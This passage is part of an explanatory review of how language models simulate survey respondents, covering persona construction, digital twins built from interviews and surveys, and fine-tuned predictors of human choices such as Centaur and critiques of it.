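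| Form of the answer | GPT-4o: attainment | GPT-4o: distribution | Gemini 2.0 Flash: attainment | Gemini 2.0 Flash: distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number | about 80% | 0.26 | about 80% | 0.39 |
| Free text, which the model then rates | 85% | 0.72 | 90% | 0.59 |
| Semantic similarity rating | 90% | 0.88 | about 90% | 0.80 |

The paper's abstract describes the 90% as a share of "human test–retest reliability", but nobody took a survey twice. The researchers split each product's participants into two random halves, averaged the ratings in each half, and correlated these averages across the 57 products. They repeated the split 2,000 times and used the average correlation as the ceiling. Attainment, the 90% figure, is the correlation between simulated and human averages, divided by this ceiling. Before that division, the correlation was 0.72, according to *Can AI predict what customers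 will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026). The 90% is therefore not the share of people whose answers the model got right, and it doesn't measure how well the model predicts sales.

A simulation could also score above the ceiling. A correlation of 0.72 at 90% attainment implies a ceiling of about 0.8, which is the correlation between two noisy halves of the human data. A simulation that matched each product's true appeal exactly would add no noise of its own, so it would correlate with one human half at about 0.89 (√0.8), an attainment of roughly 112%. GPT-4o's correlation was about four-fifths of that.

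This is still a good result, especially because the human averages were close together, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 on the five-point scale. The model also seems to have used the product descriptions. A conventional machine-learning program, trained on half of the surveys with only demographic facts and broad product features, reached 65% attainment on the other half. Semantic similarity rating reached 88% on that same half without being trained on the surveys.

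The match between the distributions doesn't show that the simulated consumers differ from one another in realistic ways, because the formula spreads every reply over several ratings. A thousand simulated consumers who all wrote the same sentence would still produce a varied set of ratings.

Maier and colleagues' own results show that the distribution can mislead. When they removed all demographic facts from Gemini's prompt, the distribution matched the human one even better, at 0.91, and the average rating was exactly right. But attainment fell from 92% to 50%. A company looking only at the distribution would have chosen the version much worse at telling a popular product from an unpopular one.

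The researchers had also adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the test doesn't show how well the method works on new ones. When they wrote new statements for a question about how relevant the product was, attainment with Gemini was 82%, compared with 91% for the simpler method in which the model rates its own text. The reference-statement method still produced the better distribution, at 0.81 against 0.62.

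Simulated differences by gender, region and ethnicity didn't reliably match the human ones, and the simulation exaggerated how much more people liked some products than others. Maier and colleagues think the method worked because the internet is full of reviews of such products, and they don't expect it to work where the model has little to draw on. *Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?* describes an outside test at the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, in which simulated consumers were too positive about brands and too similar to one another. Popular AI reports that semantic similarity rating improved the shape of their answers but didn't remove either problem.

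### Which facts to put in a persona

Giving a model more facts about a person doesn't necessarily improve the simulation. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* cites a test on more than 70,000 World Values Survey answers in which adding personas brought almost no overall improvement. The effects were concentrated in a few questions and small groups of respondents.

Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*. They tested six Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on four American and German surveys. From each survey they took ten questions on which people mostly agreed and ten on which people were divided. Adding personas brought the models' answers closer to the human distribution on the divisive questions, but moved them further from it on the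 questions where people agreed.

It makes sense that personas help more on divisive questions if the model tends to repeat the majority view. When 95% of people give the same answer, the model's default reply is nearly right for everyone, and a persona can only pull it away. When people are split, the prompt has to give the model something that varies its answers from person to person. But part of the gain on divisive questions may come from variety of any kind. Personas beat the default on average even when the researchers used the same five facts for every question, whether or not those facts were relevant.

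Choosing the right facts helped further. Fröhling and colleagues compared six ways of choosing five facts from everything the survey recorded about a person. The facts whose answers correlated most strongly with the target question and those that a conventional prediction program relied on most gave the best results. Both sets did better than the facts that the language models selected as most important. The models' selections also varied between repeated runs. Even for the largest Llama model, which was the most stable, the fact it chose most often appeared in its top five in only 58% of runs.

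To use the winning method, a researcher needs people's answers to a question to calculate which facts correlate with them. Anyone who already has those answers has less need for a simulation, so the method is more useful for a survey that repeats every year, or for a new question that closely resembles an old one.

Fröhling and colleagues cite one study in which irrelevant persona details, such as a name or favourite colour, lowered performance on tasks with correct answers by up to 30 percentage points. In another study, a person's three most relevant past opinions were as useful as a much longer persona with demographic facts, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions.

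### Personas written by a model

Surveys and censuses supply only a few facts about each person, so many developers have a model invent the rest. Given "woman, 58, Ohio, school bus driver", the model writes a page about her childhood, marriage and weekends.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, claim that simulations need this kind of detail. They took basic facts from population statistics, had a model expand them into personas of increasing detail, and gave the simulated people a standard test of the *Big Five* personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. In real people, average scores on these traits change with age in similar ways across countries. Bai and colleagues report that more detailed personas gave more stable and distinctive scores, and that the changes with age came closer to the human pattern.

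Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona Is a Promise with a Catch*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about elections and opinion polls. They compared four kinds of persona, ranging from one made only of sampled facts to a free description written by a model. The more of the persona the model wrote, the further the simulated elections shifted towards the Democrats, until the Democrats won everywhere. Telling the model to be neutral made no substantial difference.

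The drift extended beyond politics. As the descriptions got longer, the simulated people came to prefer expensive green cars to cheaper polluting ones, liberal arts degrees to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues found a likely reason in the personas. The longer descriptions were more cheerful and emotional, full of words such as "love", "proud" and "community", and they hardly mentioned hardship. The invented bus driver, for example, would probably be proud of her route and active in her church, and would be less likely to have a drink problem or a brother she no longer speaks to.

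When a model writes the persona, its habits can therefore affect both the description and the answers. This also suggests how both papers could be right. Detail makes personas more definite, which would make their test scores steadier and easier to tell apart, whether or not the detail is true. The match with human age patterns is better evidence, but it covers averages for age groups, not the votes and opinions that Li and colleagues could compare with real results. Bai and colleagues' personas also included psychological characteristics, so the personality test may partly have measured what the model had just written.

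Bai and colleagues chose not to use the stricter checks that psychologists apply to personality tests, such as whether the answers group into the same traits in different populations. They argue that even human populations often fail these checks, and that applying them would hide any gradual improvement in models. Their looser checks are reasonable for tracking progress, but can't show that the simulated personalities are close enough to human ones to use.

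Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a separate experiment by Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. Prolific simulated 996 Americans, using personas that ranged from no information to interview transcripts. It says richer personas made the simulated polls worse, although it has an obvious commercial interest in that result. The transcripts came from the real participants, so invented detail can't be the only problem.

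### Adding traits, feelings and thoughts

Some researchers add psychological structure instead of biography. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits each simulated decision into three separate requests to the same model. In the first, the model turns a participant's profile into five scores between 0 and 1, for traits such as aversion to uncertainty and sensitivity to fairness, and rules such as "risk of betrayal reduces cooperation". In the second, the model is given these scores and the situation, and describes what the person would feel and think, with further scores for states such as trust and inner conflict. In the third, it makes a decision based only on the situation and those feelings and thoughts.

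The model has to settle the personality separately, before it is given the task, so that it can't invent traits to justify a particular answer. The same personality also carries over from one task to the next, while the feelings can change with the situation.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on two well-known sets of psychology experiments, one on decisions under uncertainty and the other on students' mistaken beliefs about how comfortable their peers were with campus drinking. With all four models they tried, the method matched the human results better than prompts with demographic facts, a life story or no persona, even when those prompts included chain-of-thought instructions. Removing either the trait stage or the feeling stage made the results worse.

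The scoring was generous, however, because it divided the error on most measures by the whole range of possible values. If people were 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate in one condition than in another, a simulation with no difference at all would score 1 − 0.2/2 = 0.9 on that measure. The total also included checks that the conditions came out in the right order, which reduces the problem. Both sets of experiments are decades old and widely taught, so their results may also have been in the models' training data. The model infers the trait scores from the profile, so the scores contain no new information about the participant.

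Bang and colleagues use traits for a different purpose, to give simulated people lasting opinions of their own. They randomly draw each persona's interest in politics and the importance it places on each of six broad values, such as tradition and security. They also add random departures from the party line on particular topics, so a persona might be described as somewhat more liberal on taxes than most people who share its politics. Personas that rarely follow politics get more of these departures, because political scientists have long found that attentive voters have the most consistent ideologies.

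The method then reduces the randomness in each persona's answers and adjusts the totals to match published survey percentages for each party. On Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, its personas reproduced the correlations between people's opinions better than six other kinds of persona in every survey, when all seven kinds were about as consistent as real people. The correlations still differed more from the human ones than a second human sample's would, and the improvement on GPT-6.1 Sol was only partial.

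Because the departures are random, they don't reflect any real person's views. A simulated Republican who is given liberal views on taxes, for example, isn't based on a particular Republican. The method can therefore make a simulated public more realistic, but there is no reason to expect it to improve a digital twin of a specific person.

### Results that repeat without becoming accurate

Companies that use simulated respondents may be reassured when a second run gives the same results as the first. Steffen Jahn and colleagues tested whether this reassurance is justified by running a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with both human participants and ones simulated by ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on their research centre's blog, CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), summarises the study.

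The researchers generated simulated respondents in three ways. The simplest was to request a whole batch in a single prompt. An iterative method generated respondents in sequence, and a two-stage method first created a diverse set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample. On average, the batches passed 59% of the checks for consistency between waves. The iterative method passed 75% and the two-stage method 86%, almost the same as the 87% for the human samples.

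Agreement with the human answers improved much less, and its average stayed below 0.50 under nearly all conditions. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable from week to week. Opinions of the products and the relationships between answers, which are often what a company wants to know, were less stable. Rerunning a simulation can reveal that it is unreliable, but it won't expose an error that recurs every week, such as a wrong estimate of how people feel about plant-based burgers.

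### What a prompt can and can't repair

Prompting works best when the fault is in an answer's form. A list of permitted options prevents unusable replies, and in the largest models Ahnert and colleagues tested, it also made answers depend less on how the options were labelled and ordered. Agreement between answers to different versions of a question was 0.74 with the list and 0.27 when answers were read from first-token probabilities, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Asking for free text or percentages can move a model's answers away from the middle of a scale, and a plain instruction can make a simulated customer less enthusiastic.

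It is much harder to prompt a model to give the right answer for the right person. Rewording an instruction doesn't tell the model what shaped someone's opinion, such as union membership or a bad experience in hospital. It usually trades one error for another, such as random answers for partisan ones, or trades a realistic distribution for a useful ranking. *Your Next Respondent Might Be an LLM*, a set of guidelines for market researchers, points out that a prompt can add only the variety that the researcher thought of. A human sample can also include variety that the researcher didn't expect.

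The best setup also depends on the purpose. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) simulated Europeans' attitudes to AI with four models in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted individuals most accurately, but GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3 Flash or Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes came closer to the spread of human answers. A wider spread could, however, come with a badly wrong average or a poor match to individuals. All four models had particular trouble with attitudes to specific uses of AI at work, so a setup that does well on general attitudes still needs checking against human answers before anyone relies on it for a narrower question.

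## Personas built from detailed records of real individuals

A short persona leaves out most of what shapes a person's opinions, and a long one written by a model fills the gaps with invented details. A digital twin instead uses a real person's answers from a long interview or several hundred survey questions.

Two well-known tests of digital twins seem to contradict each other. Researchers at Stanford University reported in 2024 that their twins predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when asked again. Researchers at Columbia University later found that twins built from longer records were hardly more accurate than twins built from a few demographic facts. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the teams measured and in how closely their records related to the questions they asked.

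### Making a twin

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 Americans from spoken interviews conducted by an AI. The AI asked 99 scripted questions that sociologists had written for another project, starting with a request for the person's life story. After each reply, a language model decided whether to move on or ask a follow-up question. If someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, for example, it might ask about their favourite trails. The average participant got about 82 follow-up questions and spoke about 6,500 words.

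To question a twin, the researchers gave GPT-4o the whole transcript and the survey question. They added notes about the participant that the model had written in the role of a psychologist, economist, political scientist or demographer, whichever suited the question. The model then described the kind of person who would choose each answer, explained why this participant might choose it, and predicted the participant's answer.

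A long questionnaire can replace the interview. The participants in Twin-2K-500, the public dataset behind the Columbia twins, spent almost two and a half hours answering questions over four sessions. More than half of the questions come from personality tests. The rest cover thinking skills, economic preferences, well-known biases, reactions to prices and 14 demographic facts. Peng and colleagues, who ran the Columbia tests, found that a summary a tenth as long as the full 128,000-character record worked about as well.

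### What the 85% figure means

After the interview, the Stanford participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, and two weeks later they answered them again. The twins gave the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time, while people repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the headline result:

normalised accuracy = 68.85% / 81.25% = 0.85

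The twins got just over two-thirds of the answers right, which corresponds to a score of 0.85. Random guessing would have got 27% right and scored 0.33. Twins given only a few demographic facts scored 0.71, so the interview added 0.14.

Peng and colleagues objected that the data weren't public, so outsiders couldn't tell how far the interviews had already covered the test questions. Park and colleagues later searched for overlaps and dropped 27 questions, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay during the participant's childhood. The latest version of their paper also replaces GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 and adds twins built from each person's other survey answers.

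The table gives the new results. Its last column covers five games played with real money, such as deciding how much of $5 to give to a stranger. The column shows the correlation across people between the twins' choices and the participants' choices, averaged over the five games.

| What the prompt contained | Survey answers predicted correctly | Correlation in the games |
|---|---|---|
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.02 |
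| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.04 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.10 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.11 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.11 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.44 |

Using interview and survey answers together closed about 65% of the gap between the accuracy of predictions from demographic facts and the consistency of people's own answers. This is good evidence that a detailed record can improve predictions about a person. In the interviews, participants had directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and given some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

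A twin may not need the full two-hour transcript. Removing a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the full transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered it to 68.7%, so accuracy depended much more on what people said than on how they said it.

The twins did much worse on the games. Even the best were poor at predicting who would be more generous or trusting than others, although people's own choices were fairly stable over two weeks. Knowing someone's life story and opinions on public spending apparently helps little in predicting how much they will give a stranger.

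Three of the Stanford researchers co-founded Simile, the simulation company, and a fourth holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but an independent replication would still be valuable. The Columbia project does not replicate the study, because it used different records and questions.

### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues recruited researchers from several fields to design studies on topics they knew well. They registered plans for 19 studies in advance, with 164 outcomes ranging from willingness to share a news article to views on hiring algorithms. A total of 1,784 people from the Twin-2K-500 sample took part in at least one study, and their GPT-4.1 twins answered the same questions.

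| What the prompt contained | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Personas built from the full record scored 0.002 higher in accuracy than those built from demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. Their advantage in correlation was clearer. The correlation without any persona isn't zero because some participants saw different versions of the same question, and the model's answers varied with the version.

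The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their average answer was typically 0.352 standard deviations from the human average, a gap that Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying about ten people.

Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with the temperature set to zero. The twins ranked people more accurately on thinking skills, personality and attitudes to technology, and less accurately on politics and on questions where one answer makes a better impression than another.

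### Five distortions

The later version of the Columbia paper, which *Science Advances* published in 2026, groups the twins' errors into five distortions. Park and colleagues then tested their Opus 5.5 twins for the same five and got mixed results.

*Insufficient individuation* means that a twin's answers stay too close to those the model would give with no persona. On average, the Columbia twins' answers differed from the no-persona answers by 0.175 of the answer scale and from the real person's answers by 0.252. According to the headline of a press release carried in Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, twins perform more like generic personas than like the people they are based on.

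Good forecasts of individuals should stay closer to the typical answer than people's real answers do, so that comparison is weaker evidence against the twins than it seems. The distances show that the twins couldn't predict much about individuals on these questions, but not that guesses further from the typical answer would have been better.

*Stereotyping* means relying on demographic facts when much more information is available. The full-record twins were only 0.132 away from twins given only demographic facts, and further from both the no-persona answers and the real people. Adding 500 answers therefore changed the predictions very little.

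Park and colleagues found neither problem in their best twins, at least by a similar test. Twins built from both the interview and the survey answers gave the same answer as the real person 73% of the time, as a demographics-only twin 69% of the time, and as the no-persona model 64% of the time. Twins built from only one of the two records still leaned slightly towards the demographic prediction.

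*Representation bias* means that twins fit some groups better than others. The Columbia twins were most accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. This may be partly because some groups answer less consistently. In the Stanford sample, the people with the least education and lowest incomes also changed their own answers most over two weeks, which makes them harder for anyone to predict. The accuracy gap between education groups was 6.9 percentage points for predictions based on demographic facts and 2.7 for those based on the interview and survey answers. When people answered the same questions again themselves, the gap was 3.5 points.

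The *ideological biases* mostly favoured both people and technology. The Columbia twins were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people are fair and trustworthy. They were also more accepting of hiring algorithms and found targeted advertising less intrusive. But they rated ideas as less creative for having come from a human. Interviews can reverse some of these biases, since Park's interview twins had a slightly lower opinion of other people than the participants did.

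Peng and colleagues call the last distortion *hyper-rationality*, which is the over-rationality described earlier. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to give it even when the real person didn't. The twins also didn't show the *compromise effect*, in which people are more likely to choose an option once a more extreme alternative makes it look like the middle choice.

People often stick with whichever option is already selected. The digital twins did so strongly in a well-known experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because they had learned the published finding but not the habit behind it. A company that tested its twins only on classic experiments would overestimate how closely they behave like people.

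In Park and colleagues' study, richer records reduced seven of the eight distortions measured, but not over-rationality. The over-rationality index measures how much closer the twins' choices in the money games are to the most profitable choice than people's choices are. It was 0.042 for twins built from demographic facts and 0.043 for twins built from the full record.

Rationality may not explain the twins' choices in these games, however, because they seem to have stayed near the model's default. When players could contribute to a shared pot that paid each contributor back only 50 cents per dollar, people put in 74% of their money and the best twins 56%, which was more profitable. In a trust game, where sending a dollar brought back about $1.41 on average, people sent 68% and the twins only 52%, which was less profitable. With no persona, the model handed over exactly half in both games.

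### How much of an individual the record captures

In Twin-2K-500, 61.2% of the variance in people's departures from the average answer to each question was stable, mostly because of leanings on particular questions. Ahn and colleagues found that the GPT-4.1-mini twins recovered about a third of people's general tendency to answer high or low, but only about a tenth of these question-specific leanings.

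People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the question-specific part. This figure follows from the amount of noise in an answer. Stable leanings made up 54.8% of the variance and noise 38.8%, so an earlier answer can account for

54.8 / (54.8 + 38.8) = 0.585

of the stable leanings, or roughly 58%. The twins never saw those earlier answers, so nobody should expect them to reach 58%. But the comparison shows that most of what they missed was a lasting feature of the person, and not a passing mood.

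Ahn and colleagues also reanalysed the Columbia studies, using the GPT-4.1 twins at temperature zero. GPT-4.1's answers explained 0.10% of the variance in people's departures from the item mean with no persona, 2.19% with demographic facts and 4.44% with the full record.

The last figure is small, but it clearly reflects information about the individual. When the researchers matched each twin's answers with a different participant in the same study, and repeated this 10,000 times, the explained variance never exceeded 0.036%.

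### Better at ranking people

Giving digital twins the full record doubled the explained variance, from 2.19% to 4.44%. The Columbia accuracy score does not reflect this improvement. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographics-only twins might both answer 3, while full-record twins might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, but only the full-record pair shows which person feels less in control.

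On the real version of that question, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. For a researcher who wants to know which people feel powerless, the higher correlation is a large improvement.

The average improvement is much smaller. Suppose we pick two participants at random and use their twins to guess which of them gave the higher answer. If answers follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the chance of guessing correctly is

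½ + arcsin(r) / π,

where r is the correlation across people. For the average Columbia correlation of 0.197 this gives 56%, compared with 55% for demographic facts and 50% for a coin toss. For the question about control it gives 69%. A company with a long list of customers to rank might find some use for a 56% chance, but it is of little help in deciding what one particular customer thinks.

Twins built from the Stanford interviews ranked people better on personality. Across people, the twins' Big Five scores correlated with the real scores at an average of 0.56, compared with 0.86 when people retook the test. In their main text, Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 for the same twins, but they calculated it across the five traits within each person. Personas built from demographic facts alone reach 0.73 on that measure, because most people have a similar pattern of high and low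 traits.

### Missing information or unused information

The twins' predictions may be weak because the records don't contain the relevant information, in which case researchers need to ask people different questions. If the information is there but the model fails to use it, they need a better model or a better way of training one.

Ahn and colleagues tried to find out how much the records could reveal by using *ridge regression*, a conventional statistical method. For each question, it predicts a person's departure from the item mean, d, as a weighted sum of that person's earlier answers, x:

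predicted d = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

It chooses the weights that minimise

Σ(d − predicted d)² + λ × Σw²,

where the first sum runs over people and the second over weights. With hundreds of earlier answers to choose from, some will line up with the new answers by chance. The second term discourages large weights, which makes the formula less likely to rely on such coincidences, and λ sets how strongly it does so. The researchers then tested the formula on people whose answers they hadn't used to fit it.

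| | Variance explained by the twins | Variance explained by ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia studies | 4.44% | 9.00% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 5.28% | 15.35% |

The comparison favours the regression, and Ahn and colleagues don't present it as a fair one. The regression was fitted to other participants' answers to the same question it had to predict. If anxious people tend to dislike hiring algorithms, for example, the regression can estimate that link from the data, but the language model has to infer it from general knowledge. A researcher with a completely new question wouldn't have those answers and so couldn't use the regression.

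Even so, the regression shows that the records contain two to three times as much usable information as the twins extracted. It also suggests that a lot is missing, since in Twin-2K-500 even 15.35% is only a quarter of the 61.2% that is stable. The rest may be absent from the records, or related to them in ways too complicated for a weighted sum to capture.

Park and colleagues made a similar comparison using a program that combines many small decision rules. After training on about 840 other participants' answers to each question, the program correctly predicted 72.6% of answers from people's survey records. The Opus 5.5 twins with survey answers reached 69.3%, about the same as the program after training on 200 people. With interviews, the twins did much better than the program, reaching 69.4% compared with 61.6% for the program, which was given a numerical summary of the transcripts.

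The Stanford and Columbia results probably differ more because of how relevant the records were than because of how good the models were. Moving from GPT-4o to Opus 5.5 raised accuracy by about four percentage points for every kind of Stanford persona, including the demographic one, so the benefit of adding a detailed record was almost the same with both models.

The Stanford twins also had records that were very relevant to the survey questions. To predict whether someone thought sex before marriage was wrong, the model was given that person's answer about sex between teenagers. The Columbia twins had to predict opinions on subjects such as hiring algorithms from personality tests and economic preferences. On the money games, where the Stanford records were less relevant, the Stanford twins ranked people even less accurately than the Columbia twins did on average.

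Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within Twin-2K-500. On ten questions about people's own support for policies, the twins' predictions of question-specific leanings explained 13.4% of the variance in departures from the item mean. On 29 questions outside that policy task, they explained only 0.4%, although people's leanings were nearly as stable. The records include each person's party and ideology, which probably helped with the policy questions. However, twins don't always do well on political topics, and the Columbia twins did worse than average on them.

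Ahn and colleagues say that this contrast can't settle whether the information is missing from the records or present but unused. A more direct test would be to add a few closely related questions to the same people's records. If the twins' predictions then improved sharply, missing information would be the main problem.

*Psych-201*, a collection of psychology experiments, gives a more pessimistic result. Binz and colleagues placed a short interview before each participant's transcript, with facts such as age, gender, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis, and any available questionnaire answers. The effect on predictions ranged from a Cohen's d of −0.02 for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct to 0.02 for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. It was just as small in experiments on child development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

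That result is evidence against adding a few facts to a record of behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about digital twins. Most of the transcripts already contained the participant's earlier responses in the same experiment. Someone's last 50 choices in a gambling task probably reveal more about the next one than their nationality does, so the added facts had little to contribute. The interviews were also much less detailed than 500 answers or two hours of conversation.

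Whether a twin is worth its cost depends partly on how relevant its records are to the questions researchers want to ask. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games. An interview twin then answered 244 questions for about $0.72. This is cheap for researchers who have many more questions on the subjects the interview covered, but Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion would be of little use for studying exercise.

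Twins are also a poor substitute for an existing poll when estimating the overall distribution of answers. On 132 questions that the General Social Survey had asked in 2022, its published answers differed from the participants' overall distribution by an average total variation distance of 0.071, compared with 0.106 for the best twins. The twins were much better at predicting individuals, with 71.8% of answers correct, compared with 56.3% for guessing the survey's most common answer for everyone.

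## Fine-tuning on large collections of human answers and choices

The regression that outperformed the digital twins had learned from other people's answers to the same questions. Fine-tuning can give a language model a similar advantage by training it on thousands or millions of real responses. Researchers hope that what the model learns carries over to new people and new questions.

### Two training targets

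Most of these projects train the model to predict individual responses. The model reads a record of what a participant has seen and done so far, and training makes the participant's actual next response more probable. The quantity to minimise is the average negative log-likelihood,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(response | instructions and everything before it),

where the sum runs over all N human responses. Psych-201 uses the same score to test models.

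This target rewards realistic uncertainty. If someone's record suggests a 70% chance that they will press the left button next, the model does best by giving that button 70%. But a model can also lower its loss by learning any regularity that helps predict choices. If people tend to repeat their last choice, for example, it can learn that habit without learning anything about the game.

The other target needs only the percentages from a survey. It measures how far the model's answers are from a group's:

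distance = Σ q(option) × ln[q(option) / p(option)],

where q is the share of the group that chose an option and p is the model's probability for it. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, now between people and the model. If a group splits 60–40 and the model predicts 92–8, the distance is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.92) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.08), or 0.39. It grows very large when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people choose, so this target penalises lost variety.

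Reducing the distance and reducing the loss come to the same thing, as Kang and colleagues note about the original training of base models. In the earlier example, where people split 60–40, a perfect forecast has a loss (average negative log-likelihood) of 0.67 and a 92–8 forecast has a loss of 1.06. The difference, 0.39, is the distance. The 0.67 depends only on the people, so training can lower the loss only by reducing the distance.

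A model trained on individual records can learn which answers tend to come from the same person. Group percentages lack this information because they don't show which members gave which answers. A model trained on them could match every percentage for Republicans while its simulated Republicans held random combinations of those opinions.

Like total variation distance, both targets ignore the order of the options. Neither target measures how the model behaves when it continues from its own earlier answers instead of a real person's.

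### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, the best-known model trained on individual responses. The researchers built it by training Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments, on subjects such as gambling, memory and learning. The researchers rewrote each experiment as text by hand and computed the training loss only on the human responses.

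Their method, *quantised low-rank adaptation* (QLoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to each layer of the model:

output = XW + α × XL₁L₂

Here X is the layer's input, W is its original table of weights, and α sets the strength of the correction. L₁ and L₂ are narrow tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million weights. With a width of 8, the two narrow tables together contain only 131,072, or 0.2% as many. Across the whole model, the number of added weights was 0.15% of the original number, and training took about five days on a single processor. Longer training made the model *overfit*, or learn details of the training data that don't apply elsewhere.

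The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%, as well as on experiments that weren't in Psych-101. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. The cognitive models are formulas that psychologists developed for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the training experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
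| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A score of 0.44 corresponds to giving each human response a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. In the new story, magic carpets replaced the spaceships looking for treasure. The gambling task was a fairly mild change, since Psych-101 included similar tasks with two options and with more than three. Logical reasoning was a bigger change, because the researchers had deliberately left all such experiments out of the training data. Centaur also predicted people's responses well in six other kinds of experiment that it hadn't been trained on, including moral decisions and economic games.

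Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them, but the comparison gave Centaur an advantage. The researchers fitted each cognitive model once for all participants, whereas Centaur could adapt to each participant by reading their earlier choices. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out that psychologists normally fit such models to each person separately.

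The comparison with Llama is fairer, because both models are given the same transcripts. In 2026 Binz and colleagues repeated the comparison on tasks from Psych-201 that were new to Centaur. Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than Llama did, by an average Cohen's d of 0.28. The standard error was 0.10, so the true average is plausibly between about 0.1 and 0.5. Even so, 0.28 is about twice the average loss from ordinary post-training.

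### Does Centaur use the instructions?

A participant's earlier choices can help a lot in predicting the next one. Suppose someone repeats their last choice 80% of the time in a game with two options. A model based only on this habit would score 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss (lower is better). Centaur might therefore predict people well while using little information about the task.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested this by separating the task from the history of choices. Centaur still did better than the specialised cognitive models when the prompt contained no psychological task, but it did worse than them on some tasks when they removed the history of choices.

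Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar test on the four tasks where Centaur had been most accurate. One version removed the instructions but kept the description of each round. Another removed everything except the choices. A third replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J, whatever came before or after.

Centaur did better than the cognitive models on all four tasks, both without instructions and with the misleading instruction. With only the list of choices, it still did better on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues.

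The misleading instruction is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The rest of the transcript still showed a real person's choices, which weren't always J. A reader who understood the instruction could see that the participant wasn't following it, and should ignore it when predicting the next choice. Centaur was trained to predict participants' choices, so ignoring the instruction may have been the right response to the prompt.

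The test with a list of bare choices is harder to dismiss, because it shows that on two tasks much of Centaur's advantage over the cognitive models could come from patterns in the sequence of choices. But on every task Centaur predicted significantly better with the original prompt than with any altered one, so it was also using some of the text missing from the list. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that a test of four tasks doesn't refute the broader research programme, but does shift the burden of proof onto Centaur's supporters.

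Centaur's creators had not responded to Live Science's questions about these findings when it published its article. Their later results on Psych-201 are relevant to the charge of overfitting, because a model that had only memorised its training experiments wouldn't improve on new ones. But the results don't settle the dispute about shortcuts, because people repeat themselves in many kinds of experiment, and a model that had learned to exploit this would also do better on new tasks.

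Language models may also get some of Centaur's advantage without training on human choices. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models information about the structure of one of the tasks, a game in which each choice leads to a second one. The models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The result doesn't show that the same method would work for the many other tasks in Psych-101.

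### When Centaur plays alone

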